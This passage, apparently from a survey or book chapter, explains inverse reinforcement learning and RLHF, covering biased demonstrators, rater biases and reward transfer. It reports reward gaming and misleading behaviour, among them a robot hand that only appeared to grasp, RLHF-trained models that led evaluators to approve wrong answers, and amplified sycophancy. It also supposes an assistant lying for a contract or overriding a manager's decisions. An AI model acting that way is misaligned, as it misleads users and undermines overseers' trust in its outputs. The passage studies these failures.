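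Their simulated town has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two doughnut shops. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a meal at the café is worth 10 to a diner and a doughnut is worth 6, and that the diner divides the value of any reward d steps away by 1 + d. At the start, the café is five steps away and worth 10/6 (about 1.7), while a doughnut shop on the way is three steps away and worth 6/4 (1.5), so the diner sets out for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café, still two steps away, is worth only about 3.3, so the diner goes in. A diner who foresaw this would take a longer route that avoided the shop.

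In one test, a diner went to a doughnut shop twice and reached the café once, by the longer route. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the diner preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. The model with both biases gave a 59% probability that the diner preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the diner preferred the café. They were almost evenly divided, so their answers agree with the model mainly in being uncertain.

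Other experiments gave stronger support. A group of 120 people who had already seen evidence that the diner liked the café rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of the later trips. People who knew nothing about the diner suggested a false belief or an ordinary preference more often than temptation, and the model also ranked these explanations higher.

The diner's route doesn't show that the wish for a doughnut at the shop door is a temptation and the earlier plan to eat at the café is what the diner really wants. That assumption comes from outside the data. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), an economics paper about people whose preferences may change before they act, describes the same difficulty. If the change comes from temptation, the original preferences seem the right ones to use, but if it comes from illness or parenthood, the new ones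 do. Most people can make this judgement about lunch. It is much harder when someone abandons a career plan at forty, and close friends may disagree about whether that person lost their nerve or changed their mind.

A list of biases can also omit the one that explains a mistake. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, as people commonly do. A method that could explain mistakes only by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant that believed this might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

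### What mistakes can reveal

An observer can learn something about people's values from their mistakes, if the observer models those mistakes correctly. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared simulated people with different biases and found that some biased people revealed more about their reward function than perfectly rational ones did.

One test involved a car merging into traffic. The driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. The four were equally likely, so identifying the right one took two bits of information, the equivalent of two yes-or-no answers. Watching a driver who planned three steps ahead supplied about one bit, and watching one who planned five steps ahead supplied 0.8. A driver who planned seven steps ahead supplied almost none, because far-sighted drivers merged in much the same way whichever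 reward function they had. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed were easier to identify because they went off the road to overtake.

Random mistakes can be informative for a similar reason. A perfectly rational person always chooses the better of two options, so their choices don't show how much better it is. A Boltzmann-rational person sometimes chooses the worse option, but less often as the gap between the two grows, so the size of the gap can be inferred from how often they choose each one. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases the reward can be inferred completely from Boltzmann-rational behaviour but not at all from perfectly rational behaviour.

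In 20 randomly generated worlds, every bias tested except one, drawn from prospect theory, helped inference at some strength. The paper suggests training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate tasks to robots, which resembles how a teacher in an assistance game gives up a little reward to convey more information.

All these gains depend on knowing the bias, though an approximate model was often good enough. An observer that treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In many cases, an observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, or mistook one form of short-sightedness for another, still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

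Chan and colleagues used simulations because they let the experimenter choose each simulated person's bias and know their true reward. With real people, the experimenter would have to find out their rewards some other way, such as by asking them. If the experimenter was wrong about which biases affect people's answers, they could not tell from the results.

### Learning mistakes from examples

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of writing it by hand. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried a reward or penalty. There were twelve types of simulated people. Some were perfectly rational, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Each type also had a noisy version.

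The researchers assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This assumption alone doesn't get around the theorem, because someone who seems to seek a reward in every task could equally be avoiding its negative in every task. The researchers therefore tested two further assumptions. In one version, the system knew the true rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks and used them to learn how the person planned. In the other, it knew none of the rewards but started with a planner trained to imitate a perfectly rational person, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

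| Method | Share of the possible reward obtained |
|---|---|
| Assume people are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Assume people are Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. Without assuming that people are nearly rational, the system learned almost nothing useful about what they wanted, but it predicted their actions best. When the researchers moved the walls and left the rewards in place, it predicted the actions of perfectly rational people with 72.4% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for the method that had known rewards and 63.6% for the one that started from a rational planner. It was also the most accurate for short-sighted and overconfident people. An engineer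 who chose between these methods by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that was worst at learning what people wanted.

Shah and colleagues were cautious about the two methods that worked, because a neural network is an imperfect planner. For perfectly rational people, an exact planning algorithm obtained 98.1% of the possible reward, while the learned planners obtained about 87%. They concluded that the loss from imperfect planning outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. Their figures are somewhat more favourable to learning than this conclusion suggests. The exact algorithm assumed rationality, so it obtained only 8.7% when people were Boltzmann-rational and averaged 71.9% over all twelve types.

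*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) later removed much of the loss by training a network to infer the reward directly from behaviour, without learning a planner. The network learned from examples of behaviour paired with the true reward. On Shah and colleagues' grids, it scored close to the maximum for every type of simulated person.

Schwarzer and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated robot arm. In one task, the arm had to pick up an object and move it to a target, but the demonstrations showed it only reaching towards the target without touching the object. On a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means the object is at the target, a robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82. One trained on the true rewards scored 0.90, and three standard methods that imitate demonstrations scored 0 or less.

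In a simpler task, the arm only had to reach a target, but the demonstrations circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace. The system still scored 0.93, compared with 0.96 for training on the true rewards. A method that assumed the demonstrator was rational would have sent the arm to the wrong place, but the labelled examples showed that the demonstrations were on the wrong side. Labels can therefore be enough to decide even between opposite explanations of the same behaviour.

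This took a lot of labelled data, with 10,000 labelled situations for each of 1,280 tasks. With 80 tasks and 100 labels each, the score for reaching fell to 0.50. For picking up and moving the object, with similarly misleading demonstrations, it fell to 0.02. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data and a flexible enough network, the method approaches the best result the behaviour allows, as long as people behave the same way when the method is used as they did in the training examples.

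Both approaches that use labels assume that somebody already knows what people want in the training tasks. This is reasonable for games and assigned work, since nearly everyone who enters a chess tournament wants to win. But nobody has a collection of careers or city plans labelled with their true value to the people concerned. A system could use what it learned about people's mistakes in chess to interpret their career choices only if the mistakes were alike, and Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. Assuming that people are nearly rational avoids the need for labels. This assumption is reasonable for someone finding their way across a grid, but it is least plausible where people most need help, as with the smoker in denial about the risks.

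For larger aims, the most promising labels are probably people's own considered judgements. The manager could look back over a year of meetings and mark the delays she regrets, and a system could learn to recognise similar ones. This also assumes that her judgement is better in hindsight than it was at the time. Most people would accept this in most cases, but hindsight has biases too, and she can't yet look back on a decision whose effects will take decades to appear.

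### Whether there is a fact to find

Some of the evidence for the conjecture that the correct account is unusually complex also raises doubt about whether a correct account exists. If the manager's view of her own mistakes depends on who asks and on the order of the questions, there may be no fact about what she "really" wants. The split between planner and reward would then be a convenient way of describing her, and no amount of neuroscience or labelled data could show which split was correct.

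But a question without an exact answer can still have many wrong ones. It may be unclear whether the manager's caution is a weakness or part of her character, but she certainly doesn't want the opposite of everything she does. A system could act on judgements that stay the same however the question is worded, and leave the rest to her. Such judgements would cover appointments, software bugs and a good deal of medicine, but much less of city planning, where people's considered judgements often conflict.

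Another reply is that people partly decide what they want as they go along, which favours the kind of thought partner that Ludwig and colleagues proposed. But an assistant involved in the decision can also influence it. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the resulting purchases that people like the products. Under their proposed test, which uses the planner and the reward, a machine overrides a person's preferences if it puts them in a situation where their behaviour serves their reward function badly.

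The test identifies the manipulative advertisement, but a machine that simply leaves a person alone also fails it, because an imperfect person's choices fall short of their aims even when nobody interferes. A machine confident that it knew the manager's mistakes would therefore have a reason to take her decisions away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework does not yet include self-determination, which she may well value more than a prompt decision about the branch.

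## How reward learning has worked on language models

Developers of language models have long used *preference learning*, a close relative of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). People compare two outputs, and a computer infers a reward function from their choices. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and video games, so its record on chatbots is the most direct evidence so far on whether reward learning transfers from narrow systems to general ones.

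### From backflips to chatbots

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train machines to do things that people can recognise but not demonstrate. Nobody can show a one-legged simulated robot how to do a backflip, for example, but most people can tell a good attempt from a bad one. The researchers showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. The contractors typically answered in three to five seconds.

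A neural network turns these answers into a reward function. If r_A and r_B are the total rewards it assigns to clips A and B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β set to 1. The Boltzmann formula is then exp(r_A) divided by exp(r_A) + exp(r_B), and dividing the top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives the version above. Equal rewards imply an even split. A reward gap of 1 means 73% of answers should favour the clip with the higher reward, and a gap of 3 raises this to 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded answers as probable as possible.

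Christiano and colleagues made one correction to the formula to allow for human error. Without it, a person would be expected to choose the worse of two clips only once in about 22,000 comparisons when their rewards differ by 10, so a single careless click could distort the reward function. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the expected error rate at 5% or more however large the difference in reward.

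The system trained on its current reward function while people continued to compare pairs of clips. It chose pairs for which several versions of the reward network gave conflicting predictions. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and it produced a less elegant flip.

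Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, explain how developers apply the same idea to chatbots. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it then learns to imitate example responses to users' requests. Next, people compare pairs of responses, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to score responses using the formula above. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version. If this last step worked perfectly, the probability of each response would become proportional to

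its old probability × exp(β × reward),

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. The whole process is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Comparisons are usually cheaper to collect than demonstrations. Raters can also recognise better responses than they could write themselves, so the model is not limited to the quality of human-written examples. This partly answers the objection that a system learning from people can only mimic them. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a popular method, adjusts the language model to fit the comparisons without training a separate reward model.

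### What raters get wrong

A rater is suboptimal when they choose the response that is worse by their own standards. The formula allows for such mistakes if they are random and become rarer as the gap in quality grows. Random mistakes cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a bias that most raters share does not, because more data only gives a more precise estimate of it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may err in the same direction, so checking whether they agree won't remove the bias.

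Length is the simplest example. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that in one set of human preference data, chosen responses were less than 2% longer than rejected ones on average (956 characters against 940). But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which collects earlier findings, notes that RLHF can turn a slight skew towards length into a large one. The bias is also hard to correct. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length-related biases in every reward model it tested. Developers had trained some of these models on data selected to remove the preference for long answers, but this could introduce the opposite fault, with short wrong answers scoring higher than correct ones.

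Raters may also favour responses that agree with the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for this bias in three large sets of human comparisons. They used an AI grader to score how far each response agreed with the user. The grader matched the majority of human judges on 92% of test items.

| Dataset | Who compared the responses | Preferred response agreed more | Equally | Less |
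|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement is fairly weak, and much of it is justified, since a good assistant should agree with a correct statement. Cases where the user is wrong are more revealing. When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, raters in Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable response 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, while raters in Community Alignment chose it 2.3 points less often. Evidently, not all human feedback rewards flattery, but it isn't clear whether the raters or the questions caused the contrast, because the datasets differ in both.

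*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that even a weak bias among raters can have a large effect after training. Suppose raters choose a response that endorses a user's false belief over one that corrects it 55% of the time. The reward model then scores endorsement higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If the original model endorsed such beliefs 20% of the time, ideal training with β at 10 multiplies the odds of endorsement by exp(10 × 0.2), or about 7.4, which raises the share of endorsements to 65%.

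Reward learning can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on whether raters favour responses that endorse a user's mistakes or correct them. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions to which a user had suggested a wrong answer. On roughly 30% to 40% of these prompts, responses that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average than responses that corrected it. Picking the highest-scoring of many candidate responses made the language model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

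The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward when a response endorses a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.2 would exactly cancel the raters' bias. But someone has to identify the false beliefs first, and they cannot be identified from the comparisons.

Other mistakes happen because raters can't check what they are judging. In an early OpenAI experiment, a robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The engineers solved this by adding thick lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

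With language models, the equivalent is a wrong answer that reads well. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared how accurately people could evaluate a model's answers before and after RLHF. On a question-answering task, people's error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with a task-specific reward model, and from 40.8% to 48.2% with a general one. On programming, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. People's approval of the answers increased by 6 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. The experiment covered only two kinds of task, but it suggests a difference from learning to drive. The algorithms that later used the recordings made near Cologne had no effect on the mistakes the filmed drivers made. In RLHF, the system in training writes the answers that people judge, so it can earn reward for errors they fail to notice.

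Raters can disagree without any of them making an error. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, three people rank three responses from best to worst as 3, 1, 2; 2, 3, 1; and 1, 2, 3. Two of the three people prefer response 1 to response 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. No set of scores can reproduce these majority preferences, and the best-fitting reward model scores all three responses equally, as it would if everyone had guessed. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) argues that something similar can happen among certified mental-health experts, who may apply coherent but different clinical philosophies. Averaging their ratings treats these differences in principle as noise.

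### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning is a form of imitation learning, so its errors can compound. Zeng and colleagues show that supervised fine-tuning and IRL both maximize the probability of the demonstrated responses, but IRL also requires the policy to be the best one for some reward function, after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

On its own, this condition rules out very little. Almost any policy is the best one under some reward function. That function is 1/β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for each response and the starting model's. This is the language-model version of the account in which the manager always wants whatever she does. IRL can improve on fine-tuning only if the reward function has to be simpler than this, or if training adds new information.

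The method that Zeng and colleagues describe does add information, because it uses the model's own responses. The reward model learns to score the demonstrations above the language model's current responses, the language model trains to earn higher scores, and the two steps repeat. This looks much like RLHF in which the demonstration is always the preferred response. IRL treats a demonstration as a choice from all possible responses. Under a simplifying assumption about the starting model, RLHF's reward learning is IRL with only two options, the responses that the rater compares.

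In tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, two rounds of IRL raised the score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions, from 5.37 to 6.60. The model had already been fine-tuned to imitate the same collection of demonstrations, so the improvement required no new examples. SPIN, a related method without a separate reward model, reached 6.16 after one round but dropped to 3.29 after the second.

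*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) introduces PARED, a method that restricts the reward function so that people can inspect it. PARED describes each response by eight numbers that cover its helpfulness, harmlessness, mix of topics and length. A simple classifier uses these numbers, their squares and their products to tell demonstrations apart from the language model's own responses. The reward for a response is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that the response is a demonstration. As the language model changes, PARED retrains the classifier on the model's latest responses.

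The researchers used 4,000 demonstrations, half for adult users and half for children. Each audience had its own reward function, with the same features but different weights. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred each trained version of a 3-billion-parameter model to the original, leaving out ties.

| Training | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|
| PARED alone | 72.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 79.0% |
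| Fine-tuning, then maximising helpfulness and harmlessness scores directly | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% |

PARED worked best as a second stage after fine-tuning, although the uncertainty ranges for PARED and DPO overlap slightly. With only 500 demonstrations, it raised the win rate from 57.9% for fine-tuning alone to 65.5%. It also beat direct maximisation, presumably because the demonstrations show how the qualities of a good response fit together, while direct maximisation only maximises two scores. But on a second model, Gemma 3 4B, direct maximisation did better, reaching 75.9% compared with 61.8% for PARED after fine-tuning.

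Because the reward function was so small, the researchers could see how it failed. When they stopped retraining the classifier, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word), and the win rate fell to 58.1%. The classifier's weights showed that it rated longer responses as more likely to be demonstrations. Retraining kept responses near 648 tokens. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, with win rates of about 84% with or without retraining.

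Like DriveIRL, PARED scored its options on a few features chosen by engineers. But DriveIRL's features included physical quantities such as time to collision, whereas PARED's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness come from another AI model. Much of the judgement about what makes a response good is therefore built into the features before IRL begins. Despite the paper's title, PARED's demonstrations came from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rather than from people, and those in Zeng and colleagues' tests were also AI-generated. Both experiments support the claim that IRL can learn more from good examples than imitation does, but they don't test how it copes with human mistakes.

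### Recovering the reward behind a trained model

IRL may be more useful for auditing AI systems than for learning from people. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) used it to infer what small language models had learned from reinforcement learning. They trained models of 135 to 410 million parameters to avoid toxic language, with a known toxicity classifier supplying the reward. For each model family, they then collected 20,000 pairs of responses, each with one response from before the training and one from after. They applied IRL to these pairs to try to recover the reward, treating the later response as preferred.

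Patel and colleagues' method gives extra weight to failures, meaning pairs that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Many reward functions fit a pair in which one response is clearly better, so closer pairs do more to narrow down the possible functions. To test the recovered reward, they used it to retrain an original model. About 6% of the model's responses were toxic, compared with 9% when they used a reward from standard IRL and 4% when they used the true one.

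Success at sorting responses was again a poor guide to whether the reward was right. The version that best sorted toxic from non-toxic responses found its failures without toxicity labels. Its reward was 0.82 away from the true one on a standard measure of distance, while the rewards from two standard IRL methods were 0.69 and 0.71 away. A version that used labels to find failures came closest, at 0.63. These figures are from the paper's results table and contradict its discussion, which states that the unlabelled version had the smallest distance.

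Recovering a machine's reward is much easier than recovering a person's. These models had been trained to maximise a single known reward, so their behaviour fit the method's assumptions far better than that of a manager who keeps postponing a decision. Researchers could also check the recovered reward against the one used in training, which they can't do for a person.

Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that current methods throw away much of the effort that goes into safety training, a problem they call *alignment waste*. RLHF and DPO tie the results to one model's parameters, where developers can't easily inspect or correct them, or reuse them in the next model. Malomgré and Simoens propose learning a reward function directly from expert data, without training a policy at the same time. Automated attackers would search this reward function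 for flaws, experts would review the important ones, and engineers would patch and retest the function.

The proposal revives Ng and Russell's idea that the reward function is the part worth keeping. It is still an untested research agenda, and it has a weakness that better engineering may not fix. Its reward measures how closely an answer resembles what experts do. Unless a reviewer intervened, it would give a low score to a good answer that no expert would have thought of and a high score to a mistake that experts commonly make.

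### Automatic checks and written principles

Developers can also base the reward on automatic checks of the answer, which are often possible in mathematics and programming, instead of inferring it from human behaviour. Zeng and colleagues describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with such checks, for example by running programs against test cases. One reproduction of this work gave 1 point for the correct format and −1 for an incorrect one, then added 2 points for a correct answer, −1.5 for a wrong one and −2 for a missing or unreadable one.

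This approach needs no behavioural model because it doesn't depend on anyone's choices, so a rater's preference for long or flattering answers can't affect the score. But the reward reflects only what the check tests. A version of R1 trained purely on these rewards mixed languages in its answers, so DeepSeek added fine-tuning and preference learning in later stages. Waymo similarly had to combine its simple penalty for near-collisions with imitation.

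Much of what people ask of a general assistant has no such check. Developers can also write principles in plain language and have an AI judge score responses against them. Shapira and colleagues see their results as evidence for such methods, which need not inherit the biases of human raters. A written principle can also settle a question that behaviour leaves open. If raters tend to reward flattery, a developer can state that flattery is a fault. That statement is a normative assumption, in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms.

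The judge still has to interpret the words. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model write marking guides for 20 desirable qualities, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning flattery. The guide for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. The researchers then trained a small language model under each guide, and again under a guide that favoured the opposite quality. The models trained to show the qualities agreed with users inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to show the opposites. The effect was small, and the researchers had chosen the qualities because they were likely to produce it. When they picked 20 qualities at random, the differences went in both directions.

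Explaining the reasons for a principle may make it harder to misread. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, a document it uses to train its Claude models. An earlier version was a list of separate principles. The new one mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Under the constitution, when Claude's aims conflict, it should generally put not undermining appropriate human oversight above its other aims, including ethical ones, because training may have left it with mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Carey similarly argues that a safeguard should still work when the designers have got the reward wrong.

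A language model trained on written principles still has to learn from people. It can apply a word such as "honest" because it has been trained on a vast amount of text in which people use the word, and that text is also a record of human behaviour. With written principles, though, people's descriptions of good conduct count for more than their conduct. An assistant trained this way would probably give more weight to the manager's regrets than to her 95 postponements. The company that writes the constitution makes that choice, though most people might agree with it.

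### What carried over

The algorithm carried over almost unchanged, and some of its assumptions fit text better than traffic. A rater sees exactly two responses, so the options they considered are known, unlike those of the shopper who overlooked the cheaper peanuts. The transition function is also trivial while a model is writing, because adding a word to a text has a completely predictable result. This advantage disappears once an assistant starts sending emails or running a business, because the consequences then depend on other people.

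The assumption that human error is mostly random worked well enough for route planning but not for language models, because raters share biases and training can magnify them. Developers have responded with length corrections, penalties for agreeing with the user, automatic checks and written principles. Each adds information, from outside the raters' comparisons, about which human judgements to distrust. This supports the sceptics' claim that the hard part is modelling human error.

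Language models have only a partial counterpart to the hand-written safety filters used in driving. A developer can block certain kinds of request, but nobody can write an equally simple test for bad advice about a career or a medical treatment.

Still, preference learning has been more successful than the sceptics' narrow examples might suggest. Safe RLHF, for instance, greatly reduced harmful responses using the same comparison formula that taught a robot to do a backflip. The method works across many subjects as long as people can tell a good response from a bad one. In the terms used earlier, this is narrow value learning in many domains at once, but it does not give a system a standard that remains reliable where the raters' judgement fails.

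Giving an assistant more information about its user can make it more likely to agree when a correction would serve the user better. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 language models with a one-paragraph description of the user placed before each question. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of a different person made little difference, so the extra text alone did not explain the increase.

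## Whether a learned reward holds up beyond the data it came from

Developers train reward functions on data from situations that people have already faced or judged. A general-purpose assistant also has to act in unfamiliar situations, do some work better than its teachers can, and search hard for whatever earns the highest score. A reward function that fits its data well can fail under any of these conditions.

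### New environments

Ng and Russell claim that a reward function carries over to new settings better than a policy does. This depends on the reward function describing what a person wants and leaving out how one particular setting works, but inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can easily produce one that mixes the two.

Suppose a person delivers post from the lobby of a building. Corridor A leads to the mail room, where a delivery is worth 10. Corridor B leads to a cupboard, and the only way out is back to the lobby. With a discount factor of 0.9, going straight down corridor A is worth 10. Visiting the cupboard first adds two steps, which lowers the value to 0.9² × 10, or 8.1, so the person always takes corridor A.

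The true reward function, which gives 10 for reaching the mail room, explains this behaviour. Another function, which gives 0 for taking corridor A, −1.9 for corridor B and 0 for leaving the cupboard, also explains it. The numbers in this second function are what each move loses compared with the best move available. They differ from the true rewards only by terms that cancel over a journey.

A robot now starts in a second building, where corridor B leads to the mail room and corridor A to the cupboard. The table gives the value of each first move, assuming the robot then makes the best moves according to the same reward function.

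| First move | True reward, first building | Inferred reward, first building | True reward, second building | Inferred reward, second building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor A | 10 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Corridor B | 8.1 | −1.9 | 10 | −1.9 |

In the second building, a robot that maximises the inferred reward walks back and forth between the cupboard and the lobby forever. The inferred reward captures only that corridor B is a waste of time in the first building, and includes nothing about delivering post.

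Fu, Luo and Levine described this problem in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) and proposed making the reward depend only on the state, not the action. In the example, such a reward could favour the mail room but could not penalise the choice of a corridor. The paper proves that, under a condition on how states connect, and if what the expert wants also depends only on the state, a state-only reward that explains the expert's behaviour works in every environment. *f-IRL* (2020) applies the same proof to another method. *oIRL* (2020) also tries to separate rewards from their environment, and has the system learn actions made up of several steps.

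Fu and colleagues tested their idea on a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to run. They then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy copied from the original robot scored −59 and didn't move forward. A robot trained on the inferred state-only reward turned to face forward, crawled on its hind legs and scored 130, while one trained on the true reward scored 315. When nothing changed, the state-only restriction lowered performance. On a standard running task, the state-only reward led to a score of 892, compared with 1,840 for a reward that could also depend on actions.

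The restriction suits a robot that has to reach a destination, but people often care how an assistant achieves a result. A manager who is pleased with a new contract may be appalled to learn that her assistant lied to get it. Engineers could include whether the assistant lied in the state description, but they would have to know in advance that it mattered.

Another remedy is to collect demonstrations in several environments, since a reward that explains what someone does in both buildings cannot depend on which corridor is which. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested this in small, randomly generated worlds that shared the same 20 states and 5 actions but differed in what the actions did. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations drawn from up to ten of these worlds and was then tested in 1,000 new ones. The table shows each method's loss in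 the worst new world, multiplied by 100. In the first column of results, the training worlds all differed from one another to a similar degree. In the second, some were alike and others were very different.

| Method | Similar differences | Mixed differences |
|---|---|---|
| Copy behaviour from one world | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Infer a reward from one world | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Infer a reward from ten worlds, visited in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
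| Infer a reward, choosing the most informative world each time | 2.86 | 12.63 |

A reward inferred from a single world did worse than simple copying, so the advantage that Ng and Russell expected appeared only with varied demonstrations. Even then, if a new world depends on part of the reward that none of the training worlds reveal, more demonstrations in those worlds cannot reduce the resulting error.

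In a set of 100 mazes, the method that chose its own worlds learned as much from 20 demonstrations as a method that visited the mazes in turn learned from 100. It often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. If an expert wanders evenly around such a maze, her behavior shows that none of the squares she can reach matters more to her than the others. Engineers can rearrange a maze or a driving simulator to get such demonstrations, but nobody can make a manager repeat a year in a different economy to see what she would do.

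*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the expert works in one environment and the machine in another. The motivating example is a car that learns from drivers on a closed test track and then has to drive on city streets. The experiment used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations. In the second environment, patients responded differently to treatment.

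The usual approach infers the reward first and then plans with it, so errors from the first stage carry over into the second. Hao and colleagues solved both problems together, which removes the main effect of one of these errors. With 2,500 expert episodes, this reduced the average squared error in the estimated value of each patient state from 83.4 to 6.7, but the average loss from the decisions only fell from 0.171 to 0.168. A variant of the joint method had more than three times the reward error of the usual approach, yet its decisions were as good as those of the main joint method. The accuracy of an inferred reward can therefore be a poor guide to how well a system will act on it.

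The method relies on three strong assumptions: that the expert is noisily optimal, that the researcher already knows the reward for giving no treatment in each state, and that both environments contain the same states and actions. The last would be hard to meet in the driving example. The test track may have nothing like a child chasing a ball between parked cars, so researchers could learn little from the drivers' behaviour there about how much to slow down for the child. A general assistant would also meet many situations unlike those its reward was learned from.

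### Doing better than the teacher

A policy trained to copy demonstrators also copies their mistakes, unless the mistakes are varied enough to average out, as they were in the chess experiments. Standard IRL has a similar weakness because it looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrations appear nearly optimal. If the demonstrator is bad at the task, the learned function will reward some of the demonstrator's mistakes.

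Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, got round this by ranking the demonstrations. Their method, T-REX, uses the same comparison formula as preference learning to train a neural network that assigns rewards to states, so that higher-ranked demonstrations get higher totals. Reinforcement learning then searches for behaviour with the highest total, which may be far better than any of the demonstrations. For example, if three poor players get 10, 20 and 30 metres into a level of a video game and are ranked in that order, the network can learn to reward distance. A system trained on this reward might cover 100 metres.

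The same ranking can also produce the wrong reward. If the players who got further also survived longer, a reward for staying alive fits the ranking as well as a reward for progress does, and the system might learn to stand still somewhere safe.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games with 12 demonstrations each, which they generated with partly trained game-playing programs. T-REX outscored the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. The table shows some of the scores, which come from the best of three training runs.

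| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

The learned reward did not always explain the system's success. In Q\*bert, it matched the true score poorly, but the system happened to find a way to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board. In Pong, the reward favoured long games with no clear winner. In Hero, the system scored nothing, although its demonstrations had scored thousands of points.

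T-REX can learn from poor demonstrations, but it assumes that people can mostly tell which of two was better. In a simulated hopping task, it still worked when up to about 15% of the pairs were ranked wrongly. When paid workers ranked the Atari demonstrations, between 63% and 88% of their comparisons were correct, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. With correctly ranked demonstrations from human novices, it beat the best human demonstrator in three of five games. It also worked in several robot tasks when the researchers ranked a learner's later attempts above its earlier ones, which assumes that the learner improves with practice.

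The manager who postpones decisions could benefit from this approach. If she ranked her past quarters from worst to best, a system might infer that she decided faster in the better ones, and recommend that she decide faster than she ever has. But those quarters may have gone well because the decisions were easy. The method assumes that whatever separated her good quarters from her bad ones will keep helping beyond the range she has experienced.

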